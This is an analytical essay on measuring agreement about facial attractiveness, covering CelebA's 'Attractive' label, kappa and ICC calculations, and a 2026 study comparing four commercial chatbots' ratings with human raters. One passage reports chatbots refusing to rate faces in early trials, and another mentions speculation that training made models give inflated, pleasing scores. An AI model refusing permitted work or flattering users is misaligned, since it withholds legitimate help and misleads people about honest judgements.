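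If the researcher can still collect data, a better option is to include more faces that the person is likely to call unattractive. Raising the share of faces the person calls unattractive from 5 to 50 percent would increase the discerning model's kappa from 0.43 to 0.80 and leave the random-looking model's near zero. However, the new kappa would measure agreement on the new mix of faces, not on the original collection. Erdmann and colleagues list nonrandom sampling among the causes of biased agreement estimates, so the researcher would need to report how they chose the faces.

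## The "Attractive" label in CelebA: two people, one model and the original label

CelebA is a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. A group led by Ziwei Liu released it in 2015, and it is the most widely used dataset for research on recognising facial features. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels. Most describe something visible, such as Eyeglasses or Bald, but one is "Attractive", which is marked yes for about half of the photographs.

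Very little is known about how the labels were made. Liu's group wrote only that a professional labelling company had supplied them. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found no description of the method and no estimate of its accuracy. According to a partial account quoted in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. Their instructions and the number of people who judged each face are unknown, so an "Attractive" label might be one person's opinion or a consensus.

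Researchers still disagree about whether to use the "Attractive" label. *RA-ClipScore* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating image generators, leaves it out because it is subjective and ambiguous. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) use it in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They edited faces along each of CelebA's 40 attributes and found that "Attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the scores of four out of five models that predict which images people prefer.

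Four published comparisons show how consistently people and models apply the label. Only the first included a chance-corrected score, so the other scores in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison on "Attractive" | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected value | What the value assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels on two copies of the same photograph | 90.5% | pi = 0.81 | Nothing further, since the base rate is published |
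| Two classifiers trained on the label, against the label | 80.3% and 81.3% | kappa = 0.61 and 0.63 | Nothing further, since precision and recall give the base rates |
| Two annotators, against each other | 62.3% | kappa ≈ 0.25 | At least one annotator called half the faces attractive |
| LLaVA-NeXT, against the label | 59.1% | kappa ≈ 0.18 | The sample had about the same base rate as the whole dataset |

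### Two copies of one photograph

CelebA's photographs come from the web, so some appear more than once with small differences in brightness or editing. Wu and colleagues used a face recognition system to find likely duplicates, then removed by hand any pairs that were merely similar. That left 5,068 pairs. In 482 of them, one copy had the "Attractive" label and the other did not.

They turned this count into an inconsistency score, which is 0 for perfectly consistent labels and 1 for labels assigned at random:

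1. The pairs contain 10,136 photographs, and 5,650 of these (55.7 percent) have the "Attractive" label.
2. If the labels were random at that rate, a pair would differ with probability 2 × 0.557 × 0.443 = 0.493.
3. So 0.493 × 5,068, or about 2,501 pairs, should differ by chance.
4. The score is 482 / 2,501 = 0.193.

This ratio of observed to expected disagreement equals one minus Scott's pi, so pi is 0.81. Pi suits this case because the two copies are interchangeable.

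The paper describes the denominator as the number of pairs expected to agree, but it should be the number expected to differ. This could mislead anyone who tries to repeat the calculation. The two readings give similar results for "Attractive" (0.188 and 0.193) but very different ones for a rare label such as Bald, where 25 pairs differ, about 297 would be expected to differ by chance and about 4,771 to agree. The published score for Bald is 0.084, or 25 / 297, so the error is only in the wording.

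### Two people, with no published base rates

Wu and colleagues also had two annotators label 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA photographs without seeing each other's answers. The annotators disagreed about "Attractive" on 377 of them. Only five of the 40 attributes had more disagreements, and High Cheekbones had the most, with 512.

The paper gives the number of disagreements but not how many faces each annotator called attractive. If either annotator called exactly half the faces attractive, the even-split shortcut gives a kappa of 2 × 0.623 − 1 = 0.246. Without that assumption, kappa could be much lower or somewhat higher.

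The limits follow from the formula that splits kappa into a prevalence index, PI = a − d, and a bias index, BI = b − c, with the cells now written as proportions. For a given percent agreement, kappa falls as PI² − BI² rises. The matching cells add up to pₒ, so PI cannot be larger than pₒ in either direction. The mismatching cells add up to 1 − pₒ, which limits BI in the same way. Putting in the extreme values gives

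lowest kappa = −(1 − pₒ) / (1 + pₒ)

highest kappa = pₒ² / [1 + (1 − pₒ)²].

At 62.3 percent agreement, kappa can be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.34. It is lowest if all 623 matches were on "attractive" and each annotator called about 188 faces attractive that the other did not. Both would then have called about 81 percent of the faces attractive. Kappa is highest if the matches were split evenly between the two labels and the same annotator called all 377 disputed faces attractive. That annotator would then have called 69 percent of the faces attractive, and the other 31 percent.

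Neither extreme is likely. If both base rates were between 40 and 60 percent, kappa would be between about 0.21 and 0.28. But if each annotator called only 30 percent of the faces attractive, kappa would be 0.10, and the published counts don't rule that out. Kappa could be calculated exactly if the annotators' base rates had also been published.

Wu and colleagues corrected the duplicate pairs for chance but ranked the attributes in this experiment by raw disagreement, which makes the rare labels look more reliable than they are. The annotators differed on Bald for only 18 photographs, or 98.2 percent consistency, but if each had called 21 people bald, they would have agreed on only 12 of them, and kappa would be 0.56.

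### A model that had not trained on the label

The fourth comparison comes from *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024). Lu and Zhong gave 1,000 random CelebA photographs to LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images. They asked it 40 questions about each photograph, one per attribute, and told it to reply only "yes" or "no". On "Attractive", its answer matched the original label for 591 of the 1,000 photographs.

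Lu and Zhong do not report the model's base rate either, but it has little effect on chance agreement or kappa here, because the base rate of the original label is known and close to half. Park and He (2026) count 20,767 photographs with the "Attractive" label in a CelebA test set of 40,520, or 51.3 percent (*Beyond Performance Disparities*). If the 1,000 photographs had the same share, the model could have called between about 10 and 92 percent of them attractive and still matched the original label on 591. Across that range, chance agreement rises only from 49 to 51 percent, and kappa falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

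The model's kappa of about 0.18 is in the "slight" band of the Landis and Koch scale, and the annotators' likely value of 0.25 is in the "fair" band, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. With 1,000 photographs in each study, the gap in percent agreement is 3.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 7.5 points. The model might therefore match the original label about as often as one annotator matches another.

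### Models that had trained on the label

Models do much better when trained on CelebA's own labels. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two image classifiers on all 40 attributes and tested them on photographs of celebrities who were not in the training set. The results for "Attractive" were as follows.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
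|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 80.32% | 80.99% | 81.23% | 0.61 |
| Swin Transformer | 81.34% | 80.60% | 84.44% | 0.63 |

Accuracy is percent agreement with the original label. Precision is the share of the faces the classifier calls attractive that have the label, and recall is the share of the faces with the label that the classifier calls attractive. Together these three figures are enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table. Writing P for precision and R for recall, the label's base rate is

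h = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)],

and the classifier's base rate is hR / P. For ResNeXt, they are both about 52 percent, so chance agreement is 50.1 percent and kappa is 0.61. The values may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same photographs to choose the best version of each classifier.

These scores have barely changed in eleven years. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) reports the CelebA group's 2015 result as 78 to 81 percent. In its own experiments, a simple network scored only 51.5 percent on "Attractive" but 97.8 percent on "Bald". A larger network, pretrained on a million everyday images, scored 76.3 percent on "Attractive". *CASL* (2026) reported 82.0 percent for MobileNetV2, a small network, which works out to a kappa of 0.64.

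One suggested reason for such plateaus is that the labels are unreliable. The duplicate pairs allow a rough test. Suppose every photograph has a settled answer and each label has the same small, independent chance of differing from it. Since 9.5 percent of pairs differ, that chance must be about 5 percent. A model that always gave the settled answer would then match the label 95 percent of the time, so random labelling errors would explain only about 5 of the missing 18 to 20 percentage points.

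This estimate could be too optimistic. If the same person labelled both copies of a photograph, the pairs would measure that person's consistency, not how much the labellers differed from each other. Something like this probably happened, since the original labels match each other far more often than Wu and colleagues' annotators did. Majority voting could also produce labels this consistent, but only with many voters. If two people agree 62.3 percent of the time, and everyone is assumed to have the same chance of giving the majority opinion, labels would need about nine votes per photograph to match on 90.5 percent of pairs. Collecting that many votes for all 40 attributes would require almost 1.5 million judgements from each of the 50 labellers, and the partial account of the labellers mentions a period of only three months. Shared instructions are another possible explanation for the high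 agreement.

The classifiers' kappa of 0.61 measures how well they reproduce one company's labelling, which might or might not match anyone else's opinions. They learned from some 160,000 examples of how CelebA's labellers had used the word "attractive". The two annotators' kappa of about 0.25 measures their agreement with each other, and neither had been trained to imitate the other. The difference between the two kappas therefore doesn't show that the classifiers understand attractiveness better than the annotators.

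### Does 79.5 percent agreement mean that a model can replace people?

Lu and Zhong argue that AI models can already replace human annotators "within certain scopes". They estimate that the model costs about $4 per 1,000 photographs, against $530 to $2,420 for people, and report that its answers match the original labels 79.5 percent of the time. They say that it does best on objective attributes and that attractiveness depends entirely on the observer. But the 79.5 percent pools all 40 attributes, and for many of these one label is so common that a model could do well by always choosing it.

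Wu and colleagues published label counts for the 10,136 photographs in their duplicate pairs. A labeller that always gave the more common answer to each question ("no" for Bald, "yes" for Young, and so on) would match 79.1 percent of those labels. LLaVA-NeXT scored 79.5 percent on its own sample, and Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed with each other on 82.3 percent of all answers. On pooled agreement, a constant labeller, a capable model and a pair of people are therefore within about three points of each other.

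Three of the attributes show differences that the average hides. The base rates for Bald and Pale Skin are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results, as was the one for "Attractive" above.

| | Bald | Pale Skin | Attractive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the original label | 2% | 4% | 51% |
| LLaVA-NeXT matches the label | 98.3% | 22.6% | 59.1% |
| A constant labeller matches the label | 98% | 96% | 51% |
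| Possible values of the model's kappa | 0.32 to 0.70 | −0.09 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.20 |

The model matched the Bald label for 983 of the 1,000 people, but a model that never answered "yes" would have scored the same if only 17 people had the label. At the usual base rate, about 21 people would have it. The model must then have found at least four of them, and its kappa could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.70, depending on how many of its 17 mismatches were missed bald people and how many were false alarms.

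Pale Skin is the opposite case. The model matched only 226 of the 1,000 labels, and about 43 of the faces are labelled pale, so it must have called between 73 and 82 percent of all the faces pale. This large rater shift lowers percent agreement to 22.6 percent. Kappa is close to zero because two unrelated judges who used the label at such different rates would also rarely match. The model and the labellers may have understood the word differently, with one taking "pale" to mean light-skinned and the other taking it to mean unusually white.

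About half the images are labelled "Attractive", so always giving the same answer would match the label about half the time. The model's 59.1 percent agreement is therefore about nine points better than chance. Only Oval Face, Brown Hair and Pale Skin had fewer matches. The pooled figure of 79.5 percent overstates the model's agreement on "Attractive" by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-Vision, on the same kind of question without training it on CelebA. It did no better overall, with an average accuracy of 77.4 percent, and its accuracy on "Attractive" was below 70 percent. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

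### Rechecking only the disagreements

Lu and Zhong also report a higher agreement figure, 89.1 percent. Two reviewers looked again at every case in which the model and the original label differed. Lu and Zhong then took a majority vote among the model, the original label and the new annotation, and counted how often the model matched it.

This procedure can raise the model's score but cannot lower it. When the model and the original label agree, they already form a majority, so the reviewers cannot overturn the match even if it is wrong. When the two differ, the reviewers decide, and the model gains a match each time they side with it.

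The 40,000 answers included 8,193 disagreements. If the reviewers had settled them by tossing a coin, they would have sided with the model about half the time, and its final score would have been 89.8 percent. They actually sided with it 3,839 times, slightly less than half, so its published score is 89.1 percent. The same vote also raises the original labels' final score, to 90.4 percent.

The result for "Attractive" is much more one-sided. The reviewers agreed with the original label on 298 of the 409 disputed faces and with the model on 111. Their votes raise the model's score from 59.1 to 70.2 percent and the original label's from 59.1 to 88.9 percent.

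The gap between these final scores is informative, even though the scores themselves are inflated. If the reviewers had labelled all 1,000 faces, the 591 on which the model and the original label agree would not have affected the gap, because a reviewer must match both or neither on each of those faces. The reviewers would therefore have matched the original label on 187 more faces than they matched the model, a gap of 18.7 points.

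Lu and Zhong's reviewers sided with the original labellers nearly three times as often as with the model. This is stronger evidence against the model than the 3.2-point gap between its score and the two annotators' agreement, because the same reviewers judged the same faces. The gap came from comparing results for different photographs and different people, and neither of Wu and colleagues' annotators was compared with the original label. Lu and Zhong do not say whether the reviewers could see which answer had come from the model. If so, the reviewers may have favoured the human answer.

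To find out how accurate labels are, researchers need to recheck some of the matches too. Wu and colleagues did this for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had been most consistent. For each attribute, they sampled at least 500 photographs with the label and 500 without it, had two people judge every photograph, and resolved disagreements by looking again. Of the photographs labelled Bald, 43.4 percent showed people who were not bald. In Lu and Zhong's vote, a model that copied those mistakes would have matched the label every time, so no reviewer would have looked at the photographs. The method cannot be used on "Attractive", because there is no correct answer to check the label against.

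### Agreement through a shared cue

A judge can match the "Attractive" label quite well from gender alone. Park and He, who audited CelebA for gender bias, sorted its photographs into seven groups by their other attributes. In six of the seven, female-looking faces had the label more often than male-looking ones. The exception was a group defined largely by age, facial hair and formal clothes, which contained very few women.

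*Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a training set of 182,599 photographs, 67.9 percent of those without the "Male" label were labelled attractive, compared with 27.9 percent of those with it. A rule that called every woman attractive and every man unattractive would therefore match the label for 67.9 percent of the women and 72.1 percent of the men, so its overall agreement would be between those figures whatever the mix of women and men.

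*Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (Kolling, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) gives a breakdown detailed enough for a full table, but only for photographs taken roughly from the front.

| | Rule: attractive (women) | Rule: unattractive (men) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original label: attractive** | 40.7% | 12.3% | 53% |
| **Original label: unattractive** | 18.0% | 29.0% | 47% |
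| **Total** | 58.7% | 41.3% | 100% |

Percent agreement is 69.7 percent, chance agreement is 50.5 percent and kappa is 0.39. The rule matches the original label more often than LLaVA-NeXT did, and more often than Wu and colleagues' annotators matched each other. It also does better than the networks Kolling and colleagues trained to recognise faces that fit three traditional theories of beauty. Their best versions matched the "Attractive" label on 56 percent of the test photographs for the golden ratio, 51 percent for facial symmetry and 44 percent for the proportions recommended by Renaissance artists.

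Kappa does not remove this kind of agreement, because it subtracts only the matches expected between judges whose labels are unrelated. If both judges favour women, their labels are related, and the extra matches count as agreement beyond chance.

Suppose two judges each call 68 percent of the women and 28 percent of the men attractive, but choose which ones at random. Their judgements would have nothing in common except the effect of gender. With CelebA's mix of men and women, they would still agree on about 58 percent of the faces, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, and their kappa would be 0.16.

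LLaVA-NeXT's kappa was about 0.18, so a preference for women as strong as the labellers' could explain nearly all of it. But the model might have had no such preference and matched the labellers' judgements in some other way. The overall counts are consistent with both explanations.

A simple check is to calculate kappa separately for men and for women. Within either group, the gender rule gives every face the same label, so its kappa drops from 0.39 to zero. If two judges also agreed about individual faces, their kappa would stay above zero in at least one group. Lu and Zhong have published LLaVA-NeXT's answers, so anyone could run this check on them.

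Labels other than gender also help predict "Attractive". Park and He trained a model to predict it from the other 39 labels, without any photographs. Its predictions matched the label 79 percent of the time, a kappa of about 0.58, which is only slightly behind classifiers that use the whole face. Youth, lipstick, heavy makeup, smiling and an oval face generally made the model more likely to predict "Attractive". The other labels therefore predict it well in combination, although *Server, server in the cloud* concluded in 2017 that "Attractive" was largely independent of them, because no single label stood out on a map of which labels appear together.

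Splitting the photographs into groups brings back the problem of lopsided base rates. Park and He also trained a network on the photographs themselves and reported its accuracy by age and gender. It was 92.0 percent accurate on older men, its best group, and 81.2 percent accurate on young women. But its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks faces with the label above those without it, was 0.40 for older men and 0.95 for young women. Average precision is lower when fewer faces have the label, so the gap does not prove that the network was worse at ranking older men. If very few older men have the label, a model can reach high accuracy by rejecting nearly all of them, and kappa would be more useful than accuracy for that group.

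Whether agreement that comes from gender should count depends on what the comparison is for. If the labellers really did find the women in these photographs more attractive, a model that reproduces this preference has learned part of their opinion. But it has not learned which women or which men they preferred. An app that ranked faces for one of those labellers would need to predict these preferences within each gender, and a kappa calculated over men and women together could be as high as 0.39 for a model that had learned nothing about them.

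## Four commercial models and 2,513 human raters: where the line is drawn

CelebA's labels were yes or no. Psychologists more often ask people to rate faces on a scale, and turning those ratings into yes-or-no labels requires choosing a cut-off, the rating above which a face counts as "attractive". That choice can determine whether a model appears to agree with people more or less than people agree with one another.

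In August 2026, *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, by Santiago Grandas and four colleagues, compared judgements of attractiveness by 2,513 people and four commercial models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. It used 102 photographs from the public Face Research Lab London Set, which shows men and women facing the camera with neutral expressions. The people had rated the faces for an earlier project, on a scale from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). Newer models exist, and Claude Sonnet 4 was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

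Each request contained one photograph and the rating question, and the model had no memory of other faces. Some models refused to rate faces in early trials, so Grandas and colleagues added an instruction to respond only with a number. After that, only Claude refused, in 10 of its 612 requests. The exact question put to the human raters is unpublished, so the researchers used the wording from another study by the same laboratory.

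All five researchers work for Qoves, which sells personalised beauty advice, and four own shares in it. The company could benefit from a finding that general-purpose chatbots flatter their users. However, the photographs and human ratings are public, and the researchers registered their plan before collecting the models' ratings.

### The same order, higher scores

| Judge | Average rating | Standard deviation |
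|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.87 |

People rated the average face about one point below the middle of the scale, while every model rated it above the middle. The models also used less of the scale. None gave a 1, and only Grok gave a 7.

The researchers compared how judges ranked the faces using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the faces identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. For each model, they averaged its correlations with 2,501 individual raters. Claude, GPT and Gemini scored between 0.43 and 0.46, and Grok scored 0.33. The average between two people was 0.35, so by this measure three of the models agreed with a person better than another person would, on average.

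The result was the opposite for absolute agreement, which also requires the scores themselves to match. Grandas and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. There are several kinds of ICC, and theirs, called ICC(2,1), starts from a model that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out:

rating = overall average + effect of the face + effect of the judge + whatever is left over.

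The ICC is the variance due to the faces divided by the total variance from all three sources. If one judge is more generous than another, the variance due to judges rises and the ICC falls. Suppose a person rates five faces 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The rank correlation between their ratings is a perfect 1, but the variance is 2.5 for faces and 2 for judges, so the ICC is 2.5 / 4.5, or 0.56.

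The ICC between a model and a person ranged from 0.08 for Grok to 0.19, compared with 0.27 between two people. All four models therefore did worse than a second person at scoring the faces, although three did better at ordering them.

For two judges and a large number of faces, the ICC is approximately

2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²],

where r is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the judges' standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their average ratings. With GPT's figures and a correlation of 0.45, this gives 0.19. If GPT's average rating came down to 3.02 and nothing else changed, it would give 0.32, which is higher than the value for two people. If GPT also used as much of the scale as people do, the ICC would be 0.45. GPT's generosity and its narrow range therefore each cost it about the same amount.

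People also differ in how generously they rate. A rough calculation from the two human figures, 0.35 and 0.27, suggests that individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. GPT's average is 1.39 points above the human average, so a few people in a hundred would be at least as generous as GPT. Grok's is 2.19 points above it, which would be very rare for a person.

Grandas and colleagues offer three explanations for the high scores and call them all speculative. Training may have taught the models to give pleasing answers, safety measures may discourage low ratings in particular, or the models' standard for an "average" face may be different because they were trained on so many casual photographs.

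The models may also have been answering a slightly different question. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale. They told about half of the women to follow their own taste and the others to predict how people in general would rate the faces. The second group gave higher ratings on average (3.79 versus 2.97), but the order of the faces was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups' average ratings of each face. If a chatbot treats "how attractive is this face?" as a question about people in general, that could explain some of its higher ratings, though nobody has tested this on the four models.

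### One cut-off for everyone

The published summaries do not contain yes-or-no labels. To see what a cut-off would do, we can assume that both judges' ratings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the averages and standard deviations in the table above, and that the correlation between GPT and a person is 0.45. This is only an illustration, because people gave whole-number ratings and statistical tests rejected a normal distribution for all 2,501 raters and three of the four models.

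If we first draw the line at the middle of the scale, so that "attractive" means a rating above 4, the expected table for 100 faces is as follows.

| | GPT: attractive | GPT: unattractive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: attractive** | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| **Person: unattractive** | 49 | 24 | 73 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 48 percent of the faces, less than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Kappa is still positive, at 0.15 before rounding, because one judge calls more than half of the faces attractive and the other fewer than half, which lowers chance agreement to 39 percent. The same effect causes the second kappa paradox.

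Most of the 52 mismatches come from rater shift. GPT calls 46 more faces attractive than the person does, so at least 46 labels must differ even if both judges rank the faces in the same order. The other 6 could be avoided without changing how many faces each judge calls attractive.

Moving the shared cut-off changes the result a great deal.

| Shared cut-off | Person's base rate | GPT's base rate | Percent agreement | Kappa |
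|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 38% | 92% | 45% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 48% | 0.15 |
| 4.5 | 17% | 45% | 63% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 80% | 0.22 |

The ratings are the same in every row, but percent agreement ranges from 45 to 80 percent. Much of the increase comes from lopsided labels. At a cut-off of 5, both judges reject most of the faces, so chance agreement alone is 75 percent. Kappa rises more slowly than percent agreement.

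The difference between 4 and 4.5 matters because human raters can only give whole numbers. "Above 4" and "at least 4" give different results when many faces receive exactly a 4, and if a paper reports only "a cut-off of 4", readers can't tell which rule it used.

### A cut-off for each judge

One way to remove the rater shift is to give each judge a separate cut-off at that judge's own median, so that each calls the upper half of the faces attractive. Agreement then depends only on the correlation, r:

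percent agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

where arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The formula for one quadrant, from which this follows, is old. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, notes that the mathematician Stieltjes knew it in 1889. A short geometric argument, close to the one in UBC's *Some hints for Problem 4, Assignment 4*, a handout for statistics students, shows where it comes from:

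1. Rescale each judge's ratings so that the median is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Call the person's score X and the model's score Y. A face is "attractive" to a judge if that judge's score is positive.
2. Write Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is a normal variable that has nothing to do with X. This gives Y the right spread and the right correlation with X.
3. Plot each face as a point with coordinates X and Z. Because X and Z are independent and equally spread out, the points form a round cloud, and every direction from the centre is equally likely.
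4. X is positive for all directions between −90 and +90 degrees. Y is positive on one side of another line through the centre, which is tilted so that the two positive regions overlap by 90 degrees plus the angle arcsin(r).
5. As a share of the full circle, that overlap is 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π. This is the probability that both judges call a face attractive.
6. By symmetry, both judges call a face unattractive with the same probability. Adding the two gives the formula.

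When r is 0, the overlap is a quarter of the circle and agreement is 50 percent. When r is 1, the two regions coincide and agreement is 100 percent. Since each judge calls half the faces attractive, the even-split shortcut gives

kappa = 2 × arcsin(r) / π.

For GPT and a person, with r = 0.45, arcsin(r) is 0.467. Agreement is 0.5 + 0.467 / 3.142, or about 65 percent, and kappa is about 0.30. For two people, with r = 0.35, agreement is about 61 percent and kappa is 0.23. (This is close to the 62 percent agreement between the two CelebA annotators, although they judged different photographs.)

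Strictly, r should be an ordinary correlation rather than a rank correlation. The two differ little for normally distributed ratings, and correcting for the difference would raise GPT's agreement by less than one percentage point.

In the illustration, the person rated only 27 percent of the faces above 4, so a median split labels many faces "attractive" that the person rated below the middle of the scale. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the person's cut-off at 4 and raising the model's until it also selects 27 percent of the faces. For GPT, the new cut-off would be about 4.8.

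| How the labels are made | Person and GPT | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's cut-off is 4 | 48%, kappa 0.15 | 69%, kappa 0.21 |
| People's cut-off is 4, GPT's is 4.8 | 72%, kappa 0.28 | 69%, kappa 0.21 |
| Everyone's cut-off is their own median | 65%, kappa 0.30 | 61%, kappa 0.23 |

The figures for two people assume that both are as generous as the average person. Pairs who differ in generosity would agree somewhat less often when their cut-off is 4.

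With a shared cut-off, GPT's yes-or-no labels match a person's much less often than another person's do, but with either of the other rules they match more often. The same reversal appeared between the ICC and the rank correlation.

A shared cut-off measures whether the judges give the same verdict, while separate medians measure whether they put roughly the same faces in the upper half. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws a similar distinction for groups of raters. Differences in generosity may hardly matter to someone choosing the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but they matter to someone selecting every face above a fixed score. A person who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is attractive wants a verdict, and GPT's would often be too generous by that person's standards. A photographer choosing the best 20 pictures out of 100 needs only the ranking.

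Raising a model's cut-off offsets its higher average ratings, but the difference between its ratings and people's can still vary by group. The people in this study rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, after allowing for age and ethnicity, while the models' gap was about 0.1 to 0.2 points. A model whose base rate matched a person's overall would therefore still tend to call more men and fewer women attractive than the person did. Because the models' gap is small, a shared preference for women's faces probably explains little of their agreement with people here, though it could explain much of the agreement in CelebA. Age is a more plausible shared cue, because people and models both rated older faces lower, by similar amounts.

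### Matching the average and matching a person

The models look much better when compared with the average human rating of each face. Claude, GPT and Gemini had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with that average, and Grok had 0.58. Grandas and colleagues also compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's and found a typical correlation of 0.59, so three of the models tracked the average considerably better than a typical person did.

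These higher figures follow almost entirely from the lower ones for individuals. Suppose that any two people's ratings have a correlation of q, and that a model's ratings have a correlation of c with each person's. Put everyone's ratings on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over thousands of people cancels whatever is peculiar to each of them and leaves only the part they share, which has a standard deviation of √q. The model varies together with this shared part exactly as much as it did with each person, so its correlation with the average is

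c / √q.

The same formula works for a person, whose correlation with every other person is q, so their correlation with the average is q / √q, or √q.

| Judge | Correlation with one person | Predicted correlation with the average | Published correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Claude, GPT and Gemini | 0.43 to 0.46 | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
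| Grok | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The consensus comparison is the same result divided by 0.59, so it is not a second piece of evidence that the models share people's taste.

The formula also gives a limit on how well any consensus can predict one person. A model that reproduced the average human rating perfectly would correlate at only 0.59 with a typical individual. With median cut-offs, it would agree with that individual on about 70 percent of the faces. GPT's agreement is 65 percent, so a better model of the average would improve one-to-one agreement by only about five points. Further improvement would require information about the particular person.

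*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness* (Goshtasbi, Hakimi and Wong, 2024) compared five websites that score faces with 24 doctors training as ear, nose and throat specialists. Everyone scored the same 40 AI-generated pictures of white women. The websites' average scores correlated at 0.84 with the doctors' average scores. This consensus correlation is higher than any correlation between a model and people in the 2026 study, but both sides of the comparison are averages, so it is weak evidence of how well one website would match one doctor.

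The websites also gave high scores, averaging 6.9 (standard deviation 0.9) against the doctors' 5.0 (standard deviation 1.8). If the scores were normally distributed, a shared cut-off of 6 would label 84 percent of the websites' scores "attractive" but only 29 percent of the doctors'. The labels could then match on at most 45 percent of the faces, even if the two sets of scores were perfectly correlated.

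### Shared and private taste

One person's ratings can predict another's only to the extent that the two share the same taste. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp argued that researchers had overstated how much taste is shared because they relied on average ratings. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) gives the example of 80 judges whose ratings have a correlation of just 0.10 with one another. Although these judges barely agree, their average ratings would have a reliability of 0.90, meaning that another 80 judges would produce nearly the same averages.

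A low correlation between two people's ratings can also come from inconsistency rather than different tastes. To separate the two, Hönekopp had people rate the same faces twice, one week apart. He then divided the variation in the ratings into shared taste, private taste and error. Shared taste is the variation between faces in their average rating. Private taste is a person's departure from that average that appears both times. If Anne rates Mary's face two points above the average in both weeks, that is private taste, but if she does so only once, it counts as error.

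| Experiment | Faces | Correlation between two people | Correlation of a person's two ratings | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, first | 77 white men and women | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.74 | 49% |
| Hönekopp, second | 60 Asian, Black and white men and women | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.72 | 56% |
| Hönekopp, third | 54 white men and women | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Leder and colleagues | 100 white men | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.80 | 36% |

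Hönekopp concluded that private and shared taste were about equally important. Leder and colleagues, who used his method, put the private share at about 40 percent when the women followed their own taste. The table's figure is 36 percent because it excludes differences in generosity; counting these as taste raises it to 44 percent. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* cites both studies as attributing roughly 60 percent of the variance in ratings to shared taste. That figure matches Leder's summary but not Hönekopp's, and it is a share of stable taste, not of all the variation in the ratings. In Hönekopp's experiments, differences between faces explained only 26 to 34 percent of the total variation.

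The two studies differ less than their headline figures suggest. All of Leder's raters were heterosexual women judging men, and in Hönekopp's study the private share for women judging men was 37 percent. Leder's group also chose faces that varied widely in attractiveness, which makes agreement easier.

Hönekopp reanalysed his data to measure how much the choice of faces matters. When he kept only the middle half of the faces, ranked by average rating, the private share rose to 84 percent. When he kept only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35 percent. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but there was far more shared taste to detect when the faces differed widely. A model will therefore agree with people more if it is tested on film stars and unusually plain faces than if it is tested on ordinary faces. A human-human baseline is useful only if it comes from the same photographs.

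Even when people agree on average, individual judgements can differ widely. In Hönekopp's second experiment, at least one judge ranked the face with the highest average rating first, while another ranked it 30th out of 60. A median split of the second judge's rankings would have put that face at the dividing line.

If one judge rates every face two points lower than another, that judge may just use the scale differently or may actually like the faces less. Treating the difference as real raises the private share in Hönekopp's three experiments to between 57 and 65 percent. He found some evidence that it is at least partly real, since judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31.

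Median cut-offs call for caution because they remove all differences in how generously raters score, even when one rater finds most people attractive and another finds hardly anyone attractive. That difference could matter to a dating app as much as how each rater ranks the faces. A chatbot's high average, however, may reflect how it learned to answer rather than any comparable liking, and nobody has a measure like looking time that would separate the two.

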